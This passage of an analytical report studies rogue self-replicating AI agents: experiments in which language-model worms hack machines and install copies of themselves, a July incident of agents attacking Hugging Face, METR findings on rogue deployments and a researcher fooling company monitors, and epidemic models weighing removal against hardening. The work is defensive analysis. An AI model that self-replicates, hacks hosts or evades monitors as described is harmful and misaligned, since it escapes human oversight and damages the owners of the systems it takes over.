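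The researchers released one copy into a closed network of 33 virtual machines, which included Linux and Windows systems and simulated smart devices. They ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each, without human help. On average, the worm gained high-level access to 23.1 machines and put working copies on 20.4, or 61.8% of the network. It took about five days to reach half the network. Because the worm could rewrite its own code, the researchers probed the machines directly as well as using its logs.

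Only 44% of individual attempts to gain administrator access worked. The others failed mostly because the model wrote faulty attack code. But when one copy of the model failed against a machine, another could try a different approach later. The copies also shared passwords and avoided attacking the same target at once.

Guan and colleagues planted at least one exploitable vulnerability on every machine in the network. The network was flat, meaning that any machine could reach any other, and it had no antivirus, active firewall or other defensive software running. The experiment shows that the worm can spread under these very favorable conditions, but not how well it would spread where most machines are patched and defended.

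The worm might also spread more slowly than reported if it started with a single GPU. To run many trials in parallel, the researchers supplied its reasoning from a shared pool of GPUs, so it didn't have to set up its own reasoning on captured machines. When they tested that step separately, it worked in 22 of 32 attempts.

The spread test still helps answer this question because the researchers chose known vulnerabilities and common mistakes, such as default passwords, so the worm didn't have to discover unknown flaws. If the owners of such a network had fixed all of those problems, this worm would probably have spread very little. It depends on existing weaknesses, as older worms do, but it can use a much wider range of them.

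This worm makes repair harder because each machine may need a different fix, whereas maintainers could stop an older worm by installing the same patch on every machine. The time available for repair is also shrinking. On three machines with flaws that became public after the model's training data ended, the worm read published information about the flaws and got full control in 41 of 67 attempts.

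Removing the worm is also difficult because it has no central controller to shut down. Guan and colleagues point out that surviving copies can retake a machine after someone has cleaned it. They describe this as a consequence of the design, but they didn't remove copies during the runs to see how quickly the worm came back.

### Palisade's replication study

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, looked more closely at the copying step. They asked models to break into a server, install a language model there and get it running. They counted a run as a success only if the new copy answered requests.

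Success rose quickly from one model to the next. Excluding runs in which the model refused, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 2 of 36 runs (6%). Opus 4.5 succeeded in 16%, and Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded in 81%. The Claude models had no access to their own weights, so they tried to install those of Qwen, an open-weight model that anyone can download. Some Qwen models copied themselves, and the best succeeded in 33% of runs.

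In a separate demonstration, a Qwen model spread along a chain of four servers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each copy broke into the next server and installed a copy of itself there, and nobody intervened after the first prompt.

Almost all of the rise from 6% to 81% was in installing the copy, and the step-by-step results suggest that it does not reflect greater hacking skill. Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 of its runs, and Opus 4.6 did so in 35 of 36. Opus 4 mostly failed afterwards, when it had to move a very large file and get the software working. The rise is therefore little evidence of whether newer models depend less on weak targets.

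The targets were easy, with one simple vulnerability each and no defensive layers. Each also stored login details where a real web application rarely would, and the prompt named the server to attack. On the open internet, an agent would first have to find a machine that it could reach and break into and that had a large enough GPU. Air and colleagues think finding such machines is probably the main bottleneck.

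People disagree about how scarce those machines are. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Ortutay that the smartest current models need massive data centres, and very little of the world's computing infrastructure could host them. But smaller models need much less. Guan and colleagues estimate from Nvidia's revenues that 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs shipped over four years, most of them big enough to run the model behind their worm. Nobody has shown how many of those GPUs are in machines that an agent could reach and take over.

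An agent might also avoid hacking. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies, suggested to Ortutay that an agent could arrange to run on an outside company's computers, possibly without the company knowing what it was hosting. Such an agent wouldn't need a software flaw, but it would still depend on money and on a seller that doesn't check its customers carefully.

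### Can capable agents make their own openings?

The strongest reason to doubt that hardening will work is that agents can now find flaws nobody knew about. Even an organisation that installs every available patch is still exposed to these flaws. An agent that could reliably find one in any well-run system would count as a driver under the spread test, as the Argentine ant does.

There is good evidence that AI agents are increasingly able to find new weaknesses themselves. OpenAI's agents found several unknown flaws in a widely used commercial product within a few weeks, and when OpenAI blocked the one it knew about, they switched to another. Air and colleagues mention that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had also discovered and exploited real vulnerabilities by itself.

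JFrog's software already contained these flaws, so strictly speaking the agents still relied on existing weaknesses. But if defenders had no realistic chance of finding a flaw first, they could not have fixed it in advance. For practical purposes, then, getting better at finding flaws does move agents towards the driver end.

How far it pushes them depends partly on whether defenders improve at the same pace. OpenAI now uses its own models to search its research systems for flaws. A repair by a supplier such as JFrog can also protect every customer that installs it, while an attacker has to exploit the flaw against each customer separately. But the agents need only one opening, while defenders have to find as many as they can.

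An agent also rarely reaches its goal through a single unknown flaw. In July the agents needed more ordinary weaknesses as well: passwords people had left in public, a test application with no login on an outside service, and leftover keys. They escaped one container through an operating system flaw that was already public. Basic controls sometimes worked where they were in place. One agent that had reached a Hugging Face worker tried to read the cluster's stored secrets but couldn't, because that worker's account didn't have permission.

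A large number of agents weakens this defence. If each agent independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way past a barrier, the chance that at least one of 700 succeeds is 1 − 0.999⁷⁰⁰, or about 50%. With 70 agents it is about 7%. These figures are only illustrative, and the real situation may have been worse than independent attempts, because an agent that found a way through could post it for the others. Removing agents and strengthening the barrier both lower the chance of a breach, so removal can help hardening in this respect.

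Agents that are good at hacking also still need computers to run on. An agent that can break into any hospital will find few machines there that can run a large model. It could use the hospital's computers to reach other targets while doing its reasoning elsewhere, as the Toronto worm did with smaller devices, but the population of agents would still need GPUs somewhere. Better hacking gives agents a wider choice of machines to take over without increasing the number of suitable machines that exist.

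So agents are probably moving from the passenger end of the range towards the driver end, but have not reached it. Whether an agent counts as a passenger or a driver also depends on the network. Ortutay notes that a company like Google could strengthen its defences, while schools, hospitals and water systems can take years to patch their software. The same agents might need a newly discovered flaw to enter Google's network but only an old password to enter a school's.

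For now, the back-seat driver label fits the July incident and the Toronto experiment best. The case for calling agents drivers rests mainly on what they may soon be able to do. That case would be much stronger if agents spread through a network whose owners had fixed the known flaws, limited what each account could reach, and monitored activity on it.

No published experiment has varied hardening and removal together. Guan and colleagues and Air and colleagues measured what agents could do against weak targets, but neither team tested both. Nobody can separate the effects in the July incident either, because OpenAI itself launched a new batch of agents after its first repair, and from July 20 it shut down agents and rebuilt systems at the same time.

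An experiment with the same four-way design as Gonzales and Arcese's meadow study would help answer this question. Researchers could secure a share of the machines in one group of test networks, delete copies of a worm at a fixed rate in a second, do both in a third and neither in a fourth. The Toronto team plans to release its test network and is arranging for vetted researchers to request access to the worm, so someone may be able to run the experiment.

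## How do removal and hardening compare in a simple model of spread?

Without an experiment that varies removal and hardening together, the best available comparison comes from a model. A simple model shows which quantities matter and how the effects of changing them compare, though it can't predict how far real rogue agents would spread.

Ecologists and computer scientists have used nearly the same model for different purposes. Levins introduced the ecological version in 1969 for species that live in scattered patches of habitat, and Lande added unsuitable patches in 1987 (Ovaskainen and Hanski, 2003, *Extinction threshold in metapopulation models*). Conservation biologists use it to estimate how much habitat a species can lose before it dies out.

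Kephart and White, at IBM, published a similar model of computer viruses in 1991. In *Computer Viruses*, White, Kephart and Chess (1995) explain that an infected computer has some chance each day of passing the virus on, and some chance that somebody will find and remove it. The patch model is exactly analogous to the simplest model of an infectious disease, in which vaccination takes the place of habitat loss.

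### The basic model

For rogue agents, let I be the share of all hosts that agents occupy, and H the share that they could use, including the ones they already occupy. Then the change in I over time is

dI/dt = βI(H − I) − rI

The first term represents spread, which depends on the spread rate β, the share of hosts that agents already occupy, I, and the share that are usable but still empty, H − I. The second term represents removal, in which defenders clear a fraction r of the occupied hosts each week. Better removal raises r, and hardening lowers H.

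The population levels off when the two terms are equal. Dividing both by βI gives H − I = r/β, so the level it settles at is

I* = H − r/β

The population dies out exactly when r ≥ βH, because there is then no positive solution.

Suppose β is 0.5 a week, H is 0.6 and r is 0.1 a week. An agent then keeps a host for ten weeks on average, and agents end up on 0.6 − 0.1/0.5 = 0.4 of all hosts. These numbers, like those in the worked examples below, are illustrative.

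| | H | r | Occupied share I* | I* if removal later lapses to r = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.56 |
| Double removal | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.56 |
| Halve the usable hosts | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.26 |
| Do both | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0, or 0.26 if any agent returns |

Halving the number of usable hosts leaves fewer occupied hosts than doubling removal. In both cases, agents end up on a third of the usable hosts, but after hardening there are only half as many usable hosts. Whatever the starting numbers, multiplying r by some factor leaves that many times as many occupied hosts as dividing H by the same factor, as long as neither change eliminates the agents. Elimination requires the same factor either way, since defenders would have to triple r to 0.3 or cut H to a third, 0.2. Changing r and H by the same factor may not take the same amount of money or work.

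The advantage of hardening grows when agents spread fast. If β were 5 a week instead of 0.5, the share of hosts with agents would settle at 0.58. Doubling removal would lower that only to 0.56, while halving H would lower it to 0.28. To eliminate the agents by removal alone, defenders would have to clear them from a host in just over two days on average. Palisade's four-server demonstration took less than three hours, so a high β is plausible where suitable targets are plentiful, although nobody has measured one on the open internet.

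The last column of the table shows what happens if defenders lose interest or funding and stop removing agents. Without hardening, agents that removal had held at 0.2 would rise back above 0.4 in less than six weeks and continue towards 0.56. But the comparison favours hardening because it assumes that repairs last forever after removal stops, and real repairs don't.

The model also gives a rough estimate of how much hardening would be enough. *Extinction thresholds* (Bascompte, 2003) describes the "Levins rule": the extra habitat loss needed to wipe out a species equals the share of habitat it occupies now. In the example, agents occupy 0.4 of all hosts, so securing another 0.4 would eliminate them, and defenders could calculate this without knowing β or r. However, the rule only applies once the population has levelled off. A population that has just started to grow occupies very few hosts,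 so the rule would badly underestimate the hardening needed.

Elimination can also take a long time. Ovaskainen and Hanski found that populations near the threshold respond most slowly to change. If defenders raise r to exactly 0.3, agents still occupy about 3.5% of hosts a year later. Raising r to 0.4 brings that below 0.1%. Defenders who do barely enough could easily think they have failed and stop too soon.

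### What happened with computer viruses

White and colleagues could compare their theory with virus incidents they had recorded among several hundred thousand PCs over six years. One event resembled a brief jump in r. The Michelangelo virus was due to overwrite data on infected PCs on March 6, 1992, and alarming news reports led large numbers of people to buy antivirus software, which they used to find and remove viruses of all kinds. Incidents fell for a few months and then increased again, as the model would predict.

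Lasting changes in how widely viruses spread came mostly from new computer hardware. The Brain virus spread between PCs that people started from floppy disks, and it nearly disappeared once most PCs had hard disks. The Stoned virus depended on 5.25-inch disks and declined as PCs moved to 3.5-inch ones. In the model, both hardware changes reduced the number of usable hosts.

The Jerusalem virus declined for a different reason. Windows often wouldn't start on a PC infected with a virus of this type, so users had to remove it even if they didn't know it was there. This raised r and kept it high, because every infection gave the PC's owner a reason to act. That counts against reading the episode as a simple victory for hardening over removal.

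Nobody switched to smaller disks to keep viruses out, either. Some other viruses worked well under Windows, and boot viruses, which infect the part of a disk used to start the computer, rose from about half of all incidents to almost 90%. This resembles secondary invasion after weeding. White and colleagues concluded that antivirus software had little to do with the major worldwide changes, though it made a real difference inside organisations that used it well.

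### A steady inflow of new agents

The basic model assumes that every new agent comes from an existing one in the same network. But AI companies might keep losing control of agents, or agents might keep arriving from networks that nobody defends. If these arrivals take over a fraction m of the empty usable hosts each week, the equation becomes

dI/dt = βI(H − I) − rI + m(H − I)

The agent population, I, can no longer stay at zero, because it grows at a rate of mH when I = 0. If m is 0.01 and r is 0.4, agents still occupy about 4.5% of hosts, even though that value of r would eliminate them without inflow. Halving the inflow reduces this to about 2.5%.

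At the starting point, by contrast, the same inflow raises the occupied share only from 0.40 to 0.41, because an established population adds far more agents than arrive from outside. Source control is therefore most useful before agents have spread, or once removal and hardening have brought them below the threshold. In between, stopping new escapes does little to reduce the population, unless the new agents are more capable than those already at large.

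Kephart and White (1992), in *How Prevalent are Computer Viruses?*, studied organisations in this position. They judged them to be below the epidemic threshold because very large incidents were rare and unusual viruses seldom appeared in clusters. Viruses still got in from outside. An average incident affected 3.4 PCs when the organisations were introducing antivirus software, user education and central reporting. By 1991, the average was 1.6.

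Most of the improvement came from preventing large incidents. Incidents of more than five PCs had been 12% of the total but accounted for 59% of the infected machines. In 1991 they accounted for 19%. An organisation that can't keep every agent out can therefore still limit how far each one spreads, so the number of incidents alone is a poor measure of its defences.

### When agents find flaws and defenders close them

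Treating H as a fixed number is unrealistic if agents keep finding new flaws. Suppose that secure hosts become usable at rate g as agents find flaws, and usable hosts become secure at rate h as defenders close them. The share of usable hosts then settles where g(1 − H) = hH, which gives

H = g/(g + h)

*Extinction Thresholds and Metapopulation Persistence in Dynamic Landscapes* (Keymer, Marquet and colleagues, 2000) derived the same result for habitat that appears and disappears. If g is 0.03 a week and h is 0.02, H is 0.6.

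This makes hardening look harder, because to halve H, defenders have to close flaws three and a half times as fast, raising h from 0.02 to 0.07. If agents start finding flaws twice as fast while defenders keep closing them at the same rate, H rises from 0.6 to 0.75. Defenders also have to keep hardening in this model, because H gradually rises again if they stop.

On the other hand, closing a flaw can do more than protect an empty host. In Keymer and colleagues' model, a species also dies out in any patch that becomes uninhabitable. If fixing a host likewise evicts any agent on it, the occupied share is

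I* = g/(g + h) − (r + h)/β

If r = 0.08 and h = 0.02, agents still lose 10% of their hosts each week and still settle on 40% of all hosts. Raising h to 0.07 brings them exactly to the elimination threshold, whereas halving H in the basic model left them on 10% of all hosts.

Wiping a server and reinstalling it with the flaw fixed would usually evict the agent. Installing a patch may not, because an agent already inside could have created its own account. Somewhat more hosts would then stay occupied than the basic formula gives.

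### Invaders that build their own habitat

Cheatgrass fuels the fires that help it spread, so an invader can increase H as well as exploit it. Gonzalez, Lambert and Ricciardi (2008), in *When does ecosystem engineering cause invasion and species replacement?*, modelled an invader that converts native habitat into habitat that only the invader can use. The converted habitat decays and eventually returns to its original state.

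In the simpler version of the model, each invader converts habitat at a constant rate b. Invaders take hold if b is greater than d/T, where d is the rate at which converted habitat decays and T is the total amount of habitat. Above that threshold, even a very small group succeeds.

For rogue agents, converted habitat would include stolen keys, hidden accounts and weakened security settings. A lake muddied by carp starts to clear within a year of their removal, but many stolen keys keep working until somebody revokes them. Unless defenders clean up what agents leave behind, d could be close to zero, and then almost any agent that creates such openings can take hold.

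In the second version, each invader converts habitat faster when there are more of them, so a small group can fail in a place where a large one would succeed. In one set of simulations, 0.5 of the 10 units of habitat had already been converted. A starting population of 1 died out, a population of 2 succeeded after a long delay, and a population of 4 succeeded quickly. But with 5 units already converted, a starting population of 0.01 was enough.

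Failed invasions can therefore make later ones easier. This is consistent with OpenAI's July 19 attack, in which agents used keys that earlier agents had left behind.

Removal also has some hope of working in the second version, because a population pushed below the critical size collapses by itself. Bascompte describes a similar threshold in gypsy moths, an invasive species in North America. Colonies where traps caught fewer than about 107 males tended to die out, and simulations suggested that killing 80% of a small colony would usually eliminate it. Rogue agents probably don't have so large a critical size, because moths have to find mates, whereas a single working copy of a model might be enough to start again.

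### From spread to harm

So far, the model has measured success by how many hosts agents occupy, but a defender also cares how much damage they do. One simple way to connect the two is

L = aI + bIφ + cφ

Here L is total harm and φ is fragility, which runs from 0 for very sturdy services to 1 for very brittle ones. (This b is unrelated to the b in Gonzalez and colleagues' model.) The first term is harm that agents do regardless of how sturdy their targets are. The second is harm that occurs only when agents and fragility are both present, and the third is harm that fragility causes without any agents, such as the harm from the faulty update of 2024. Removal and hardening reduce I, while resilience reduces φ.

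The table compares three sets of values, all of which start with I = 0.4, φ = 1 and L = 24.

| | a | b | c | L with no agents (I = 0) | L with a quarter of the agents (I = 0.1) | L with a quarter of the fragility (φ = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | 5 | 5 | 20 | 20 | 21 | 7.5 |
| Driver | 50 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 7.5 | 21 |
| Interaction | 2 | 55 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 6.9 | 6.6 |

In the passenger case, even perfect removal leaves 20 of the 24 units of harm, because they would have happened anyway. In the driver case, making services sturdier achieves very little.

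The interaction case corresponds to the harm that back-seat drivers do. Eliminating the agents leaves much less harm than reducing fragility (1.2 against 6.6), but this compares complete elimination with a partial reduction. If defenders cut either the agents or the fragility to a quarter, the resulting harm is nearly the same. Cutting both to a quarter brings it down to about 1.9.

All three cases look identical before anybody intervenes, so a defender can't use the total amount of harm to choose which kind of defence to use. For the July incident, the harm test suggests that c was small, which makes the passenger case unlikely but doesn't distinguish between the other two. Distinguishing between them would require knowing how much damage the same agents could do to a much sturdier target.

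### Where the model fails for agents that plan

The basic model treats all hosts as equally connected, an assumption that already fit ordinary computer viruses poorly. *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks* notes that these viruses persisted for a long time at very low levels, which the basic model can reproduce only if the spread rate is almost exactly at the threshold. Bascompte describes Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's alternative explanation, that the threshold can disappear if a few computers have an enormous number of connections. In that case, securing machines at random won't eliminate a virus, but securing the most connected ones works much better.

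The threshold doesn't vanish in every uneven network. Müller and Metz (2025), in *Epidemic threshold and localization of the SIS model on directed complex networks*, found that it persists where connections run in one direction. There, it doesn't depend on how the connections are distributed, but it is highly sensitive to how infection rates vary. Whether or not there is a threshold, H is a crude measure because it counts a little-used laptop the same as OpenAI's shared package store. Agents that plan would probably target the package store first.

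Target choice also affects the harm equation. If agents choose the most valuable targets, the first 1% of hosts they take could account for most of the damage. Cutting the occupied share from 0.4 to 0.1 would then reduce harm by much less than the table implies.

The rates won't stay constant either. *Adaptive Epidemic Dynamics in Networks* (Xu, Xu and Zhan, 2013) points out that most models of computer viruses come from biology and leave out important features of computer attacks. Its model lets the rates change as defenders adapt. Agents that share discoveries could raise β as they spread, and agents that learn to hide could lower r. If these changes are fast, the population may never settle at I*.

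If staff time is limited, defenders might clear a fixed number of hosts each week instead of a fixed share of the occupied ones. Suppose they can clear 4% of all hosts a week, as they did at the starting point. A population that already occupies more than 0.2 of hosts then settles at 0.4, while a smaller one dies out, which favours acting early. Hardening also becomes more powerful, since cutting H from 0.6 to 0.5 is now enough for the same staff to eliminate the agents. However, this version of the model assumes that defenders can find the last few agents as easily as the first, which is unlikely if the last ones are those that hide best.

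The occupied share also leaves out stored copies of agents, so it could fall to zero while the population still had a way back.

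## Can rogue AI agents be found and removed once they have spread?

The model represents removal as a single rate, r, but removal involves six jobs: detecting the agents, working out where they came from, locating every copy, cutting off the computing power and money that keep them going, deleting them, and confirming that none are left. Poor work on any of these lowers r.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, sets out a similar sequence for companies that train or test very capable agents. Its ten voluntary practices range from monitoring for unexpected activity to verifying and strengthening containment before agents resume operation. Most of these steps are easier for such companies than they would be on the open internet, because the companies usually run the agents themselves and have authority over the computers.

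### What can go wrong at each step

A monitor can detect rogue agents without anybody acting on the alert, as happened at OpenAI in June. False alarms make this more likely. Suppose a company runs a million agent sessions a day, ten of them rogue, and its monitor catches 95% of the rogue sessions but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest. Staff would get about 1,000 false alarms a day and nine or ten real ones. Speed also matters, and *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reports on new guidance from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, for defending government bodies and critical infrastructure.

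Attribution comes next, because it determines who can switch the agents off and whether other governments will help. RAND, a US research organisation, ran an exercise in which participants played senior national security officials advising the president on a global cyberattack. They learned only in the second turn, set about a week later, that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents with no known motives. RAND's *Infinite Potential* lists proper attribution among the main needs identified in the exercise, because it would shape the international response. A government that wrongly blames a rival state might retaliate against a country whose help it needs to clear the agents from computers there. However, the organisers chose when to tell participants who the attackers were, so the exercise doesn't show how long attribution would take.

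OpenAI took four days after Hugging Face's public disclosure to recognise the agents as its own, and could then shut them down at the source. No developer could do the same to an agent running a freely downloadable model on a hijacked machine.

Finding most of the copies is much easier than finding all of them. If there are 100 copies and defenders have a 99% chance of finding each one, independently of the others, they have a 37% chance of finding them all (0.99¹⁰⁰). With 1,000 copies, they would miss ten on average. If those ten doubled in number every week, there would be 1,000 again in less than seven weeks.

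When agents use a company's paid service, the company can easily cut off their computing power by closing the account. When agents host their own model, defenders have to persuade or compel whoever owns or rents out the machines. Cutting off income may be harder still, because fraud can draw money from a vast number of victims. Large amounts of computing power come from relatively few sellers, so it is probably easier to stop agents from spending money on computers than from making it.

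Responders may not have the authority to delete rogue agents, because the infected computers belong to other people, often in other countries. Deletion can also destroy evidence needed to find the remaining copies, so responders have to preserve records without giving the agents more time. If a model has been openly released, nobody can delete every copy of it.

Inspecting a random sample of hosts cannot confirm that every agent has been removed. If defenders inspect 3,000 hosts at random and find no agents, they can be 95% confident only that agents occupy less than about 0.1% of hosts. In a network of a million hosts, up to 1,000 could still be occupied, and this assumes that inspections never miss an agent that is present. OpenAI had better information than a random sample, but it still missed a running version at first.

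### The argument that agents could hide

Clymer, Wijk and Barnes examined these problems in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), an analysis for METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. They asked whether anything would stop agents that obtained their own weights from earning money, acquiring computers and growing into a large population.

METR found no decisive barrier to rogue AI agents spreading widely. If agents took 5% of the money made from a common email scam, in which criminals trick businesses into sending them payments, they would make hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The agents might have trouble buying data-centre chips, but METR estimated that gaming GPUs sold to consumers made up about 10% of the computing power then available for running models.

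Clymer and colleagues judged a complete shutdown impractical because the agents could spread across many hidden groups of computers. After consulting specialists, they concluded that competent agents could probably hide most of these groups using methods people already use to stay anonymous. Authorities would then have to find each group separately, and shutting one down would leave the others running.

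This judgement about what might be feasible was made two years ago and was not based on an experiment. It also depends heavily on the agents being "competent", since hiding a large operation for months requires them to avoid mistakes that human criminals often make.

The main argument that rogue agents could be found is that they become easier to detect as their numbers grow. More agents need more chips and electricity, make more payments and attack more people, and any of these could reveal them. This is a good reason to doubt that a very large population could stay secret.

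A larger population of rogue AI agents is easier to notice, but its members are not necessarily easier to find. Suppose each hidden group of computers running the agents has a 1% chance of being discovered each month. With ten groups, authorities have about a 10% chance of finding at least one in a given month, and with 1,000 groups they are almost certain to. In both cases, they find an average of 1% of the groups each month. A larger population makes removal easier only if finding one group leads investigators to others or prompts governments to search much harder.

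Coordination could provide those leads, because messages like the ones OpenAI's agents exchanged leave traces. Agents that never communicated would leave fewer such traces, but they also couldn't benefit from each other's discoveries, and sharing discoveries was a large part of why the July attack worked.

### Rogue deployments inside AI companies

METR returned to the question in 2026 with much better evidence, this time about agents inside AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models for an assessment covering mid-February to mid-March. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that these agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but did not have the means to make it highly robust. METR defines a rogue deployment as a set of agents running autonomously without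 human knowledge or permission.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that the agents could not have hidden a sizeable rogue deployment from an active company investigation, or kept it running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. They could complete long software projects but were much weaker at stealth, strategic judgement and anticipating an adversary. The 2024 analysis depends on agents having these skills.

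The companies' monitors varied in quality but caught many instances of harmful behaviour. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. However, monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. The most advanced models needed to reason in written language to do hard tasks, so a company could read the equivalent of those notes. METR therefore thought the models of the time would find it very hard to defeat the monitors.

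The assessment has several limitations. Any company could withdraw silently before approving the release of its information, and METR left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solid nor central. The spring finding may already be out of date, since METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust in the following months. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities were also becoming harder to measure.

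The July incident is broadly consistent with METR's finding, which covers companies that are actively looking for rogue agents. OpenAI was slow to begin a serious investigation, but once it did, it shut its agents down within about ten days.

It may also become harder to tell when a search for rogue agents is needed. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026), a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, compared the roughly thousand agents that attacked Hugging Face with the groups, possibly hundreds of times larger, that companies would run if they automated their research. Kokotajlo expects people in that situation to rely on explanations from AI systems. A thousand rogue agents would stand out less among hundreds of thousands of authorised ones, so the argument that large operations are easy to notice is weaker inside an AI company than outside it.

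### What happened after botnet takedowns

Defenders have decades of experience with botnets, networks of hijacked computers that criminals or spies control remotely. Botnets are a useful comparison because they also spread across machines whose owners don't know about them. But the comparison probably makes removing rogue AI agents look easier than it would be, since a botnet relies mostly on the intelligence of a few people, who can be arrested or cut off from their machines.

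Emotet was among the largest botnets. The US Department of Justice counted more than 1.6 million infected computers worldwide between April 2020 and January 2021. Police from eight countries then took over its servers, and in April 2021 German police used them to make Emotet uninstall itself from victims' machines. This was about as thorough as a takedown gets, because the servers let investigators reach every connected copy.

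Emotet returned in November 2021, when computers already infected with TrickBot, another criminal botnet, began installing a new version of it. By March 2022, researchers at the network company Lumen had counted about 130,000 infected machines. That is far fewer than before, although the two counts cover periods of different lengths. The operation had substantial benefits, since it nearly eliminated Emotet for ten months and left a smaller botnet afterwards. But it did not remove the other malware through which Emotet returned, and most of the people behind Emotet seem to have stayed free.

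Defenders cut off control of the Conficker worm without cleaning the machines it had infected. The worm appeared in late 2008, about a month after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it exploited, and infected millions of Windows computers. An industry group blocked or took over the internet domains from which the worm would have fetched instructions, and its creators eventually abandoned it.

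In *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (2015), Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten used data from computers that were still trying to reach those domains. Six years later, nearly a million machines remained infected. Several countries had set up national centres to help people clean their computers, but the researchers found no visible effect on the clean-up rate. The infection disappeared more slowly than Windows XP, the old operating system that many of the machines ran. Some machines also carried GameOver Zeus, malware that steals banking details, so neglected computers seemed prone to more than one infection.

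Conficker was fairly harmless on those million machines because nobody was giving it orders. A rogue agent with a working model on its host wouldn't need orders. Cutting its communications might stop it from coordinating with other copies or reaching new targets, but it could still act on the machines within its reach. Cutting communications worked against Conficker, but it is the part of that response least likely to carry over to self-hosted agents.

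Results have been more encouraging for Mirai, which infects internet-connected devices such as cameras and routers. *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin et al., 2019) reports a randomised trial with 220 internet customers whose devices were infected with Mirai. Their provider restricted some customers' connections until they dealt with the problem, emailed others, and left a control group alone. Restricting the connection cleared 92% of infections within 14 days, while email had no observable effect compared with sending nothing.

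Only 5% of the customers who had got rid of a Mirai infection had another one in the following five months. This is evidence that removal can be worthwhile even if defenders do not fix every underlying flaw. However, vulnerable devices in the researchers' laboratory were reinfected within minutes, and the researchers could not find a satisfactory explanation for the difference. Mirai is unusually easy to clear because it lives in a device's temporary memory, so restarting the device deletes it. Between 58% and 74% of infections disappeared even where nobody had notified the customers.

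The trial also shows how much cleanup depends on the authority to act. An internet provider knows which customer has which connection and can restrict it the same day. The national centres in the Conficker study mostly had to rely on owners who had ignored the problem for years.

In January 2024 the US Department of Justice announced that the FBI had deleted malware from hundreds of American routers in the KV Botnet, which a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group called Volt Typhoon had used to disguise its attacks. Most of the routers were old models that no longer received security updates, so deleting the malware alone could not make them safe. The FBI also changed settings to block reinfection, but restarting a router undid that protection. By November 2024 the security company SecurityScorecard was reporting that the botnet had grown back, again on outdated routers.

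### RAND's three global options

If agents had spread worldwide and posed an imminent catastrophic threat, governments might consider much blunter measures. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) assesses three that the United States could in theory use alone and at short notice. Local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, are outside the RAND paper's intended scope, so its pessimistic conclusions do not apply to every kind of removal.

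The first option is to detonate nuclear weapons at high altitude so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that a single detonation would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. Even with that many detonations, the effect on computers is very uncertain. A windowless building with metal siding would weaken the pulse tenfold, and there is no way to know how much equipment would fail without trying it.

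The collateral damage is much easier to foresee. The pulses could wreck power grids and communications that people would need to survive and to fight any remaining agents. Meanwhile, agents might restore themselves from backups. Other nuclear powers could mistake the detonations for a first strike and retaliate with nuclear weapons.

The second option is to shut down the internet, either by disrupting the systems that route traffic and look up addresses, or by disconnecting cables and exchange points. The US government would have some advantage because nine of the 12 organisations that run the root servers of the internet's address directory have their headquarters in the United States. But many computers keep local copies of directory information, and a capable agent might not need the directory at all. Physically disconnecting the internet would involve more than 1,000 exchange points and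 hundreds of undersea cables, as well as private links and satellites that could carry some of the traffic.

A shutdown would also interrupt banking, public safety and industrial control systems. Vermeer points out that it would contain the agents without eradicating them. Defenders would still have to find and delete every copy, and organise this without the internet.

The third option is to release specialised AI systems against the rogue ones. Vermeer considers two kinds. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves widely and use up computing resources that the rogue agents need. "Hunter/killer AI" would enter infected systems and delete the agents. These seem more likely to work than the first two options, but they are highly speculative. Rules that keep a hunter under human control might restrict it too much to beat an opponent that has no such rules. However, the hunter could also have whole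 data centres to run on, while the rogue agents would have to search for machines they could use.

Vermeer compares releasing digital vermin to deliberately introducing an invasive pest. People brought cane toads to Australia to control another pest, and the toads became pests themselves. If people lost control of the vermin or the hunters, those systems would be rogue agents too, and governments would have given them the ability to break into computers.

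Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, and that this makes prevention and advance planning more important. The paper doesn't compare ways of preventing a crisis, so it gives no reason to think any of them would work. But Vermeer expects a shutdown to do the most harm if societies haven't prepared for it. This implies that repair could help removal, because a shutdown would do less harm if hospitals and banks could work offline.

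### Does removal favour agents that are harder to remove?

Removal could also become less effective over time. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide which AI systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection comes from an open environment. They argue that in an ecosystem, imperfect control favours the systems that escape it, much as incomplete treatment can favour resistant bacteria. According to their research network, HUN-REN, they therefore want human control over AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete".

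This argument requires agents to differ in ways that affect how long they survive, and to pass those differences on to their copies. Selection can't occur among identical copies of one model that run the same software with the same instructions. However many of them defenders delete, the survivors are no better at surviving than the others were.

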